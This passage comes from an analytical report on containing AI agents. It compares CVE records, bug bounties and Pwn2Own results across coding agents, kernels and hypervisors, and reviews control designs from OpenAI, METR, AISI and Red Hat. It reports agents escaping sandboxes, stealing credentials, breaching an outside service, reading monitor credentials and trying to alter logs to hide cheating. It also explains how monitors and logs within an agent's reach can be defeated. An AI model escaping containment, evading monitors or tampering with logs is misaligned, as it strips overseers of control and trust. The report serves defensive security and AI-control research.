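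Less has been published about agent software, but some of it already has long CVE lists. In a count for the first half of 2026 that Kroah-Hartman shared, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had 495 CVEs. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* ranks it fifth, behind Linux with 2,308 but ahead of Oracle and Apple, though OpenClaw is far smaller and newer than anything those companies sell. The count may be high because young agent software has many vulnerabilities or because a popular new program attracted many bug hunters, and the total can't separate these causes. It also includes every kind of flaw, not only those that let an agent escape containment.

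### Advisories for three coding agents

Eleven public records describe flaws that weakened the limits on Claude Code, Cursor or Codex, with fixes or disclosures between September 2025 and August 2026. Two of these records concern further flaws in Claude Code:

- CVE-2026-25723 was a mistake in checking commands. GitLab records that certain combinations of text-editing commands could write outside the permitted folders if the user had let Claude Code accept edits automatically.
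- CVE-2026-55607 involved Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes how a malicious project could confuse Claude Code about which folder held Git's own settings, and so get a command to run outside the sandbox.

The flaw described in ToolsLib's *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861* is the file-link flaw that Vulners lists under a different identifier, so it counts once.

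| Record | What went wrong | Fault location |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | Ran a project's code before the user had agreed to trust it | Integration code |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | Sent requests containing the user's key before the user had agreed | Integration code |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-66479 | An empty allowlist left the network open | Integration code |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25723 | The command check missed a way to write files | Integration code |
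| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725 | A sandboxed program could create a settings file | Integration code; trust handoff |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-39861 | File tools followed a link made in the sandbox | Integration code; trust handoff |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-55607 | Git acted on files in a wrongly identified folder | Integration code; trust handoff |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-48124 | Ran a hook that the agent had written | Integration code; trust handoff |
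| Cursor, CVE-2026-73217 | An extension ran a Python interpreter that the agent had replaced | Trust handoff |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-73218 | The sandbox left Docker's control connection open | Configuration |
| Codex, CVE-2025-59532 | The model could choose the folder that set the sandbox's limits | Integration code |

Integration code appears in nine of the 11 records, trust handoffs in five and configuration in one. Isolation primitives and boundary services appear in none. The counts add up to 15 because four records involve two locations each.

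This list is incomplete for every vendor. It is weighted towards flaws that security companies publicised, and seven of the 11 come from one product. It omits the Cursor and Codex flaws whose numbers were still pending when Pillar published its findings, and the two Cursor escapes that Cato AI Labs found, because there was too little detail to tell where the fault lay.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The first two records do not involve a sandbox escape, because Claude Code had not yet started a sandbox. Without them, integration code appears in seven of the nine remaining records. The empty-allowlist record belongs to Anthropic's sandbox library, not to Claude Code. Docker's open connection could count as integration code, since Cursor's engineers wrote the sandbox rules. Integration code would still rank first with any of these changes.

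However, the zero for isolation primitives means very little, because a CVE is assigned to the product whose code needs fixing. If a flaw in the Linux kernel let a program escape Claude Code's sandbox, the kernel team would publish the record, and the flaw might not appear in Anthropic's list. A vendor's advisories can therefore be almost entirely about integration code even if the layers underneath are weak. They are good evidence of which mistakes the makers of coding agents commit, but they can't be used to judge whether those mistakes outnumber the ones in kernels.

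### Terrarium and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Records from other products also cover code that is hard to classify. Cohere, an AI company, published Terrarium, a sandbox for running untrusted code. It ran Python inside WebAssembly, a format that keeps a program separate from the software hosting it, and ran both inside a container. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) traces the flaw, CVE-2026-5752, to one of Terrarium's own source files. Terrarium passed an object into the sandbox that was still connected to the host program's objects. Untrusted code could use that connection to take over the host program and gain administrator rights in the container.

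The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to NVIDIA's graphics processors, which most AI work needs. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a highly privileged helper on the host. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the helper accepted some of its settings from the container's image, so an attacker who could supply the image could take over the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before.

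Both pieces of code form part of the barrier and also connect separate components. Terrarium fits better under integration code because the part that failed was Cohere's own connection between the sandboxed code and the host program. WebAssembly worked as intended, and the container was still in place afterwards. An operator who installed Terrarium as a ready-made sandbox might reasonably object that it was the isolation layer, since isolation was its only purpose.

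The toolkit fits better under isolation primitives, alongside runc, because it takes part in creating the container and, according to Wiz, AI services at all the major cloud providers depend on it. However, it also resembles integration code, since its job is to pass something through the barrier. Wiz calls the cause a "subtle misconfiguration", but the flaw falls outside that category as defined here because NVIDIA had to change the toolkit itself, not just a user's settings.

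The same question applies to the three runc flaws of November 2025, because they were in the code that arranges a container's files. The table shows how much depends on the answer.

| Records counted | If such code counts as integration code | If it counts as an isolation primitive |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 coding-agent records | 9 integration, 0 isolation | 9 integration, 0 isolation |
| With Terrarium and the NVIDIA toolkit | 11 integration, 0 isolation | 9 integration, 2 isolation |
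| With the three runc flaws as well | 14 integration, 0 isolation | 9 integration, 5 isolation |

If Terrarium counts as integration code and the other four as isolation primitives, the totals are ten for integration code and four for isolation primitives. The ratio also depends on which products are included, and adding a few more container flaws could reverse it. In the left-hand column, any code that connects the barrier to something else counts as integration code, whoever wrote it, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. The right-hand column is closer to Anthropic's argument, which was about code with little exposure to attack. NVIDIA's toolkit and runc have had a great deal of exposure.

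Terrarium does fit that argument. Cohere has since abandoned it, so the corrected version, 1.0.1, is also the last. Its CVE record is another reason to be careful about relying on databases. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5752* lists 1.0.1 as the affected version, so an operator who trusted the record would think the corrected version was the vulnerable one.

### Attention, amount of code, age and severity

Suppose a complete and fair count still showed most flaws in integration code. Weakness would be one explanation among several.

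The most obvious rival explanation for these counts is how hard people looked for flaws. The kernel's CVE total more than tripled in a year because people, helped by AI, looked harder at mostly unchanged code. Coding agents have drawn a similar rush of interest from Pillar, Cymulate and others, and Jeremy Brown found the Terrarium flaw with AI assistance. A fair comparison would divide the number of flaws by the hours spent searching, but hardly anyone publishes those hours.

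The amount of code matters too. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, roughly 470 times as many as Firecracker. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's figures, the kernel had about 1,750 times as many CVEs as Firecracker, but only about four times as many per line of code. Even that ratio probably overstates the difference, because the kernel team assigns CVE numbers to bugs that AWS might not. Firecracker also had only two CVEs, so one more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

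Anthropic's own explanation is closest to age. Alsawaf's review gives it some support from within the kernel, because it lists the version in which each serious flaw first appeared. Six of the nine entered in version 6.0 or later, so they were less than four years old in a kernel that is more than 30. The other three were between eight and 15 years old. The sample is small, and a set of AI models picked it. Still, it suggests that the kernel as a whole is too large a unit for judging age, because long-established projects keep adding new code, as Firecracker did with its PCI option.

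Severity scores are not reliable enough to use for weighting flaws. Terrarium's flaw has a score of 9.3 out of 10, according to Intruder, while NVIDIA's has 9.0. Yet Terrarium's flaw gave an attacker control of a container, from which a second flaw might lead further, while NVIDIA's gave control of the host directly. Scorers also disagree. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026) compares two scores for the same kernel flaw. In one, the flaw is rated a serious threat to the secrecy and accuracy of data, and in the other it is rated no threat to either. Alsawaf notes that Copy Fail, which threatened a large number of containers, scored 7.8. CVE-2026-53362 has the same score, as do many flaws that nobody will ever exploit.

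### If attackers take the cheapest route

Incident reports avoid some of these problems, because an incident happens only if an attacker gets through. They have a different problem, which a small example with invented numbers illustrates.

In a hypothetical example, two systems each have a custom proxy and a hypervisor. A hundred attackers want the files inside and can get them by breaking either component. Sixty of them can spend $2,000 each, and the other 40 can spend $1,100 each. Every attacker knows what each route costs and takes the cheapest. Later, the operator repairs the proxy, making it much harder to break.

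| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of breaking the proxy | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of breaking the hypervisor | $1,200 | $1,000,000 |
| Failures before the repair | 100 through the proxy, 0 through the hypervisor | 100 through the proxy, 0 through the hypervisor |
| Cost of breaking the repaired proxy | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Failures after the repair | 0 through the proxy, 60 through the hypervisor | None |

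Before the repair, the two systems have identical records, with every failure in integration code. Both operators might conclude that their hypervisor was dependable, but only the operator of System B would be right. In System A, the hypervisor was 20% harder to break than the proxy, and the repair moved the failures to the hypervisor. The repair was still worth doing, because 40 attackers could no longer break through by any route. But if the operator of System A had followed a rule such as "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", they would have stopped worrying about the component that failed next.

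Real attackers do not know how difficult every route is. An AI agent tends to try the routes immediately available to it, and breaking a hypervisor may give it more access than it needs. The example also assumes that one repair makes a component much harder to break, which was not true of Artifactory at OpenAI. Fixing one of several bugs in a program hardly makes it more difficult to break, so failures continue in the same component.

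Distinguishing System A from System B requires an estimate of the effort each escape route takes. Dinaburg's agent needed half a day to escape through QEMU, which is one such estimate. CVE records contain nothing comparable, and most incident reports describe the route the agent took without estimating the effort that other routes would have taken.

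## What bug bounties and hacking contests record

A bug bounty is an offer to pay anyone who privately reports a flaw in a product. The size of the payment gives a rough idea of how hard the flaw was to find or exploit. A hacking contest makes a similar offer for a few days, but contestants have to demonstrate a working attack in front of the organisers.

Bug bounties and hacking contests provide four kinds of evidence: the price offered, the number of successful claims, the time a target went unbroken, and the reports that a vendor declined to reward. A researcher who expects a 50% chance of winning $150,000 can justify spending up to $75,000 worth of time on the attempt. A claimed prize therefore suggests that the attack cost the winner less than the prize, although some people also compete for reputation. An unclaimed prize could mean that the target is strong or that the prize was too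 small to attract anyone, so the time a target went unbroken is evidence of strength only if people tried to break it.

### Why the same flaw has different prices

A price also depends on how much the buyer wants the flaw. Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, the bug-buying programme of the security company Trend Micro. Its Berlin contest in May 2026 offered $50,000 for an escape from a KVM virtual machine, according to the Zero Day Initiative's rules. Google (2024) had offered $250,000 for a full KVM escape through its programme kvmCTF. Google's terms are narrower, because the flaw has to be in KVM's part of the host kernel. But Google runs its cloud on KVM, so it has far more to lose from an escape.

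Firecracker's prize at the same contest was $100,000. Childs (2026) explains in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that AWS's co-sponsorship let the organisers raise the reward. The increase therefore does not show that Firecracker had become harder to break.

Prize amounts are therefore a poor way to rank components by how hard they are to break. The Berlin contest offered $40,000 for breaking Claude Code or Codex and $20,000 for using a kernel flaw to take over Red Hat's version of Linux. The gap more likely reflects the organisers' wish to attract people to a new category than a difference in difficulty.

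### Bounties for kernels and hypervisors

Google's kernelCTF pays researchers who take over a Linux machine through a kernel flaw, including a flaw that developers have already fixed elsewhere. Google's rules give a base reward of $21,337 for the main target and three bonuses:

- $10,000 if the exploit works at least 90% of the time.
- $20,000 if the flaw was previously unknown.
- $20,000 if the exploit works without unprivileged user namespaces, which let an ordinary program act as administrator inside its own isolated view of the system.

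The last bonus exists because user namespaces also let a program reach kernel code that normally only administrators can use. A second target uses the kernel settings of Google's container service. For that target, Google pays $10,500 for an exploit that needs user namespaces or io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, and $21,000 for one that needs neither and would therefore still work after an operator had switched both off.

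The number of kernelCTF rewards is a poor measure of how many kernel flaws exist, because only the first submission for each kernel version can win on the main target. Google changes the version every two to four weeks, so that target can have only about 13 to 26 winners a year, however many flaws researchers find. An earlier version of the programme had received 42 kernel exploits when Google (2023) replaced it and moved flaws in container runtimes to a separate programme.

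Google pays $250,000 for a full escape from KVM, $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in the host's memory, $50,000 for the ability to read anywhere in it, and $20,000 for a crash. Microsoft pays up to $250,000 for an escape from its Hyper-V hypervisor and up to $15,000 for crashing the host. Dinaburg's agent froze a Firecracker host without escaping, which is the kind of result both companies put near the bottom of their scales.

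Microsoft also offers $200,000 for a high-quality report of an escape flaw without a working exploit. A working exploit adds only $50,000, so most of the award reflects the value to Microsoft of learning about the flaw. The programme has run since 2017, but Microsoft's bounty page lists no successful claims, so the award amounts can't show how often people have broken Hyper-V.

### Pwn2Own results in 2025 and 2026

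Pwn2Own is more informative because the organisers publish the result of each attempt, including failures. A contestant gets three tries of up to ten minutes each. The first winner on a target receives the full prize and later winners receive less. If an attack relies on a flaw the vendor or the organisers already know about, the organisers call it a collision and usually pay less.

At least five attacks on hypervisors succeeded at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in 2025. One team earned $40,000 for escaping from Oracle VirtualBox (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025), and another escaped from Docker Desktop. Nguyen Hoang Thach was the first at the contest to successfully attack VMware ESXi, a hypervisor that companies use on their servers. The attack required a single flaw and earned $150,000 (Security Affairs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day Two*, 2025). A second attack on ESXi reused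 one known flaw and earned $112,500 (Paganini, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025).

Thach broke ESXi again in 2026. This attack also ran code in a second virtual machine on the same host, which raised the prize to $200,000 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The table combines the published results from all three days of the contest for the targets most relevant to containing an agent.

| Target, Berlin 2026 | Top prize | Attempts | Attacks that worked | Of these, attacks using a known flaw |
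|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Hyper-V Client | $250,000 | 0 | – | – |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000, plus $50,000 for reaching a second virtual machine | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Firecracker | $100,000 | 0 | – | – |
| containerd and Docker Engine (container systems) | $60,000 each | 0 | – | – |
| KVM | $50,000 | 0 | – | – |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | $50,000 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Red Hat Linux, through a kernel flaw | $20,000 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
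| OpenAI Codex | $40,000 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | $40,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cursor | $30,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The schedule that Childs published the day before had no entries for KVM, Hyper-V or Firecracker, so their zeros do not represent failed attempts. A researcher with a KVM escape had good reason to take it to Google for five times the money. Some researchers may also have been unable to enter, because the contest ran out of slots for the first time in its 19 years, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026).

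An unclaimed prize can be weak evidence of security. KVM had a serious flaw when its prize went unclaimed in Berlin. Two months after the contest, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a 16-year-old flaw in KVM. Kim, apparently the same researcher, had won $5,000 at the contest for a different attack on the Linux kernel. Januscape might not have qualified for the KVM prize, since it threatens hosts that let guests run their own virtual machines.

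Contestants succeeded in 10 of the 11 attempts on coding agents and 7 of the 10 on ESXi, the NVIDIA toolkit and the Linux kernel combined. These rates are weak evidence of the targets' relative strength because contestants arrive with attacks they have already prepared and tested. Attacks on even a very strong target could have a 100% success rate if the only person who tried had spent a year preparing.

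Five of the ten successful attacks on coding agents were collisions, meaning they used a flaw that someone had already found, compared with one of the seven on the other targets. If people working separately keep finding the same flaws, those flaws are probably easy to find. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) supports this. It describes the flaws in the three coding agents as similar and traces them to powerful developer tools and misplaced trust between agents and users, much as Pillar did with the flaws it found.

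This favours Anthropic's view that newer code is easier to break, but the numbers are small, and the organisers' choice of entries may have affected them. It is also somewhat encouraging for vendors, because repairing a few common flaws could stop a large share of attackers. Cursor's results are less encouraging, because both attacks on it used new flaws, about six weeks after Cursor 3.0 had closed at least five routes out of its sandbox.

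### Comparing a virtual machine escape with a coding-agent attack

The 11 attempts on coding agents earned a total of $205,000, about the same as the single attack on ESXi, but the awards were for different kinds of attack. An ESXi attacker already has a program running in a virtual machine and doesn't need anyone else to do anything. On a shared server, the attack could expose other customers' virtual machines, and the extra $50,000 was for demonstrating this.

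Someone attacking a coding agent starts with control of only a web page, project or file that the agent will read, and the contest allowed several interactions by the user. A successful attacker gains control of one developer's computer, though that computer may hold passwords for much larger systems.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is a closer match for a coding agent. An attacker has to get somebody to run a specially made container image, much as an attacker targeting a coding agent has to get somebody to open a hostile project. Either attack, if successful, runs code on the host. The prizes were $50,000 for the toolkit and $40,000 for Codex, and contestants broke both several times. The toolkit is best classed as an isolation primitive, while the command-checking flaw that Pillar found in Codex was in integration code. The contest therefore provides little evidence that one kind of component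 is much harder to break when the preconditions are similar. Contestants at Berlin had also broken the toolkit the year before, using CVE-2025-23266, the container escape that Wiz described.

Contest organizers set prices assuming an outside attacker, as Google did when it rated the severity of flaws in Antigravity. Those prices may therefore be too low for a flaw that an uncooperative agent could exploit on its own.

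### What the rules leave out

Pwn2Own could not have recorded the failure that Anthropic based its claim on, because an entry against a coding agent has to run code outside the sandbox. In the Claude Cowork attack, the agent only uploaded files to an approved domain. The same attack on a coding agent would not have won a prize, and neither would the two network bypasses in Claude Code.

The rules also exclude flaws in third-party extensions not shipped with the product, and attacks that use a product's intended functions. The Docker route out of Cursor would probably not have qualified, because it required the user to have installed Docker Desktop. Each agent ran with its default settings, and Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is off by default. If the organisers left it off, the attacks on Claude Code defeated its permission checks and did not test the sandbox.

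Hypervisor bounties also have exclusions. Microsoft assumes the operator has put the virtual machine on a separate network from the host, and it generally does not reward attacks on the host's network services. It also excludes flaws that appear only after an administrator turns on an undocumented or deliberately insecure setting. Google's kvmCTF would not have paid for the libslirp escape in Dinaburg's test because the flaws were outside KVM and already had fixes.

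Such exclusions make sense for a company that wants to improve one product. But they mean that the record describes a component set up as its vendor intended, and omits operators' mistakes and connections to other products. Three of the four separate causes of the 2026 laboratory incidents were internet connections that were open by mistake or too broad. None would have qualified for the hypervisor, kernel or coding-agent prizes described here.

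Vendors' decisions on reports vary even when the attacks have similar preconditions. In both the Codex and the Antigravity attacks, an outsider would first have to get hostile instructions to the agent. OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty for the Codex command flaw, while Google downgraded both Antigravity reports. Cohen and colleagues do not give the amount of OpenAI's bounty, and Pillar mentions no payment from Google, or from Cursor for its four flaws.

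A count of paid bounties would also leave out the overly broad file share behind SharedRoot, because Anthropic did not treat it as a vulnerability. Researchers who expect a vendor to reject a type of report have less reason to look for that type of flaw again.

### AI-assisted bug finding and the number of claims

AI tools were common at the Berlin contest in May 2026. Trend Micro reports that every contestant in the disclosures its writer attended had used a language model. Nearly everyone used one to write the required technical paper, and many used a coding agent to search for flaws. Contestants said these searches produced many false alarms, so the main benefit was speed. None said they had used Anthropic's Mythos.

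Submissions reached a record, and the organisers had to choose whom to admit. The number of previously unknown flaws rose from 28 in 2025 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*) to 47 in 2026. Total payouts rose more slowly, from $1,078,750 to $1,298,250. AI probably contributed to the increase, but so did the larger number of AI products among the targets.

Successful attacks on hypervisors, by contrast, fell from at least five in 2025 to one in 2026. The organisers had dropped VirtualBox and VMware Workstation, two targets that people broke in 2025 and that carried smaller prizes, which explains much of the fall. The top prizes stayed at $150,000 for ESXi and $250,000 for Hyper-V. If AI had already made these attacks much easier, more people should have tried to claim the money, but the shortage of contest slots makes that hard to judge.

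The evidence for the Linux kernel is clearer. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes an automated system, built on language models, that found more than 300 kernel bugs within a few months. The system won several kernelCTF rewards, including one of $10,500, and earned over $100,000 in bounties overall, including those for flaws in Google's Chrome browser. KernelCTF limits how many people can win, so other teams with similar systems would mostly compete for the same rewards. Its payouts could therefore stay level while the number of usable flaws rose sharply.

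More submissions do not always mean more real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project cURL, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 because fewer than 5% of AI-generated reports were valid, according to AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026). By contrast, when Kroah-Hartman used what he called "a really stupid prompt" to generate 60 possible kernel fixes, about two-thirds were correct. Bounties may explain part of the difference, since they give people a reason to submit reports they have not checked.

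The Zero Day Initiative responded to the crowding in Berlin by restricting entry to its next contest, held in Ireland in October. Childs (2026) announced in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that the contest would be limited to 80 entries and that contestants must have already earned at least $15,000 from the programme, though the organisers could admit up to ten newcomers. The number of entries therefore no longer measures how many people have a working attack.

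Contestants at Pwn2Own Ireland earned $1,262,000 for 98 previously unknown flaws (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). Coding agents were again among the targets, and contestants hacked Codex on the first day (Antipov, 2026, *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*). Attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone earned $560,000 of the total (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). The Irish contest had no virtualization category, so Pwn2Own's latest hypervisor results date from May, three months before GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from Dinaburg's virtual machine.

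## What this means for AI control infrastructure

AI developers and government testers use sandboxes and network filters to limit the harm a model can do even if it acts against the people running it, which is a more demanding goal than protecting one programmer's laptop. Control infrastructure is everything they use for this: sandboxes, network limits, credentials, logs, monitors that watch an agent's actions, and tools for shutting the agent down.

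### Why much of it is integration code

An operator can get a hypervisor ready-made, but it doesn't come with information about which test an agent is taking, which websites the test needs or which actions should worry the staff. Someone has to write the code that connects those facts to the isolation primitives. AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, a guide released in June 2026 to the systems it uses for testing AI models, describes much of this supporting work as "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch by every team".

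The documentation for Hawk, METR's testing platform, shows how much custom integration code there can be. Hawk relies on established engines for isolation, including gVisor and Kata. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, Hawk itself reads the network settings in a task's Docker file and translates them into rules for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

Docker's network settings do not translate exactly into Hawk's. Docker can connect one container in a task to the internet and keep another on a private network, but Hawk's rules grant internet access to the whole sandbox, so both containers would get it. Hawk therefore refuses to run such a task. If an engineer had missed this difference, the private container would have gained internet access without any flaw in Docker, Kubernetes or gVisor.

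Some of Hawk's code addresses the problem Anthropic had with Claude Cowork, where an approved domain also accepted uploads. At Hawk's strict level, a proxy normally lets a sandbox fetch data from an approved host (code from GitHub, for example) but not upload to it. METR warns that an agent could still hide data in the web addresses it requests.

METR's *Isolation Levels* describes other gaps that an operator could easily overlook:

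- The strict level refuses to start a test if it cannot apply one of its controls. But the default is a looser level, usually an ordinary container, unless whoever runs the platform has changed it.
- None of Hawk's hardened engines can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor. A test that needs one has to run in an ordinary container, even at the strict level.
- Some model providers offer tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's own servers. The sandbox's network rules do not apply there, so a model in a sandbox with no connection could still search the web.

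None of this makes Hawk unsafe, and refusing ambiguous tasks is a sensible choice. But much of the code that contains agents in Hawk has probably faced far fewer attackers than gVisor has. Such code can also give an agent information. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent used the configuration around it to identify its operators and work out how an internal proxy handled its requests.

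### Monitors and logs within the agent's reach

A log is useful only if it records what the agent did, including anything the agent would want to hide. If the agent can edit the log, the operator can't conclude anything from a clean record. A monitor has the same weakness if the agent can change the monitor's settings or obtain its passwords.

OpenAI's agents came close to this in July 2026, when they read credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say what the agents could have done with those credentials. In a wider review, OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader. None of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, though a successful alteration would also be the hardest kind to detect.

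The usual protection is to keep the important parts outside the sandbox. In Hawk, a trusted program called the runner sends requests to the model, and the sandbox never holds a model provider's key. When Hawk uses Kata, it enforces the network rules from outside the virtual machine, so code inside cannot loosen them. METR also prevents a test's list of approved hosts from including the two outside services that receive Hawk's operating records. This is probably meant to stop an agent from sending them false records, although an agent in a test with unrestricted internet access can still reach them.

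Moving a program outside the sandbox is risky because the program gains access that an attacker would want. Anthropic at first ran all of Cowork's agent program inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond at all. Anthropic then moved the agent program to the host and left only code execution inside, and it considers the effect on security minimal. That is plausible as long as the program on the host treats everything from the virtual machine as untrusted. The orchestrator of AIRecon, a penetration-testing agent, failed to do this and obeyed messages from its own worker.

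Strong isolation can also hinder monitoring. A company's security software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An operator who moves agents from containers to virtual machines may therefore have to write more integration code to monitor them.

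### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its agents, it blocked the hacking test and began rebuilding the environment around the test. It required every job in its research container system to run in a microVM and at first denied all jobs outbound network access. It later removed Artifactory, the package mirror the agents had exploited, from that system.

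The longer-term design in OpenAI's August report assumes that an attacker may compromise any one job, service or machine, including through a previously unknown flaw. Under this design, several controls therefore have to fail before an agent escapes.

| Measure | Fault location it addresses | Bearing on the July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky model code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes | Isolation primitive | A kernel flaw used inside a sandbox would normally give an agent only the guest's kernel |
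| Two separate layers of network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure | Configuration and integration code | One wrong rule would no longer be enough to open a connection |
| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | Boundary service | This closes the kind of route the agents took through Artifactory |
| Automated security testing with OpenAI's own models | Configuration, boundary service and integration code | It could find an open route before an agent does |
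| Rapid shutdown of tests | None, since it limits how long a failure lasts | On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the first alert and the start of the shutdown |

The change to supporting services matters most for the Hugging Face breach, because the agents got out through Artifactory. The new design bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet directly or through another system. For web content, these jobs may use only a service that supplies stored copies, and only for specific purposes.

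That service is now a boundary service. Agents got past OpenAI's earlier web cache in May, and the report gives few details of how the new one differs. The new one should be safer if it supplies only stored copies, because an agent could not use it to send a request to a live website. OpenAI allows live fetching for other research jobs case by case, so the protection depends partly on who approves those cases.

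Virtual machines address a different part of the incident, and perhaps less of it than the table suggests. The kernel flaw of 19 July let agents escape a container running Artifactory, a supporting service, rather than a sandbox for model code. A rule about where model code runs would not have covered that container, though isolating supporting services might have. The test sandbox already ran inside a virtual machine, and two agents gained root access there.

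Two network layers help only if they can fail separately. If an engineer copies the same list of approved sites into both, a bad entry lets traffic through both. An agent with the right administrator's credentials could also change both. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines and could have exposed part of OpenAI's research system. The new design includes controls to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

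Automated testing is meant to catch settings that were once secure but no longer are. OpenAI says that these gaps often come from human error or from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, which a single review before launch would miss. In August the company was still developing both the testing tools and the company-wide shutdown tool.

OpenAI has also expanded the monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, staff on call let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the new monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident closely, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle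 an unfamiliar one.

No measure in the plan specifically addresses trust handoffs. The agents created one when they replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory with their own. Removing Artifactory closed that path, but other systems at OpenAI presumably still run files that agents have written.

### The UK guidance and its own test a year later

The UK AI Security Institute had published advice on containing agents almost a year before these incidents. In August 2025 AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divided isolation into three parts that an evaluator should decide separately:

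- Tooling: which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code.
- Host: what stops the model from escaping to the machine underneath or taking it over.
- Network: which outside systems the model can contact.

The toolkit works with Inspect, AISI's software for running tests, and offers three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes suits larger simulated environments, and Proxmox provides full virtual machines for high-risk tests. A senior manager and a technical lead are supposed to choose the protections for each test according to its risk.

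Separating the three parts stops a team from treating a virtual machine as complete containment. A sandbox can score perfectly on host isolation and still have an open network connection. AISI's own incident in July 2026, for example, began with open internet access.

The guidance therefore had the right categories, and AISI went wrong in applying them. In 2025 its main concern was that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, which makes the decision to allow internet access easier to understand. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its hacking tests. Staff will have to justify each grant of internet access, and a new monitor will be able to block actions during a test.

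Integration code is also central to the toolkit. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which keeps the test program separate from the agent. AISI warned in 2025 that an agent might eventually attack Inspect through this connection, and was considering defences. As models become more capable, the safety of the setup depends more on how Inspect handles the data returned from the sandbox.

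### Red Hat's comparison of two sandboxes

In Red Hat's July 2026 test of host and network protection, OpenShell alone blocked a theft of secrets but not a kernel attack, the Kata microVM alone blocked only the kernel attack, and the two together blocked both.

The first attack tried to send the agent's secrets to a server Red Hat had set up to record whatever arrived. OpenShell's rules allowed the agent to contact only its language model. Red Hat assumed hidden instructions had already fooled the model, so it ran the harmful command itself. This makes the result easier to interpret, because the model could not have hidden a weakness in the sandbox by refusing the command.

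The second attack used the Copy Fail kernel flaw to alter a harmless text file. Red Hat then started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether its copy of the file had also changed, which would show that the attack had crossed from one container to another. The attack did cross under OpenShell, even with OpenShell's syscall filter and file restrictions switched on.

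Red Hat sells the microVM product, so it gains if customers conclude that they need both products. Before the test, it had argued that each product would miss one kind of attack, and it chose one attack of each kind. The test is good evidence that the two products do different jobs, but it cannot show which is stronger. Red Hat published its test files, so others can repeat the test.

The more important point for control infrastructure is where the enforcing program runs. OpenShell's proxy shares a kernel with the agent it restricts. Red Hat notes that a kernel exploit could therefore, in theory, alter the proxy, and that any security tool sharing a kernel with the agent has the same weakness. This includes a monitor that runs on the same kernel as the agent.

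The combined arrangement may not remove the weakness. OpenShell ran inside the virtual machine, so an agent that took over the guest's kernel could probably disable the proxy and send the secrets out, even though the host stayed safe. The test did not cover this, because Copy Fail did not work inside the Kata guest. Anthropic's repaired Cowork proxy has the same drawback. METR's network rules for Kata and the outer layer of OpenAI's new design avoid it by operating outside the virtual machine.

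### Layers that researchers study apart

Red Hat's test is small, but academic research offers little to replace it. Rashidi sorted the papers in the July 2026 survey into 17 categories by the main mechanism each studies. Five papers propose ways to isolate an agent, and six propose ways to control its permissions. None of them directly compares the two approaches, so an operator cannot look up whether a better sandbox or a better permission system would stop more attacks, or how much using both would add.

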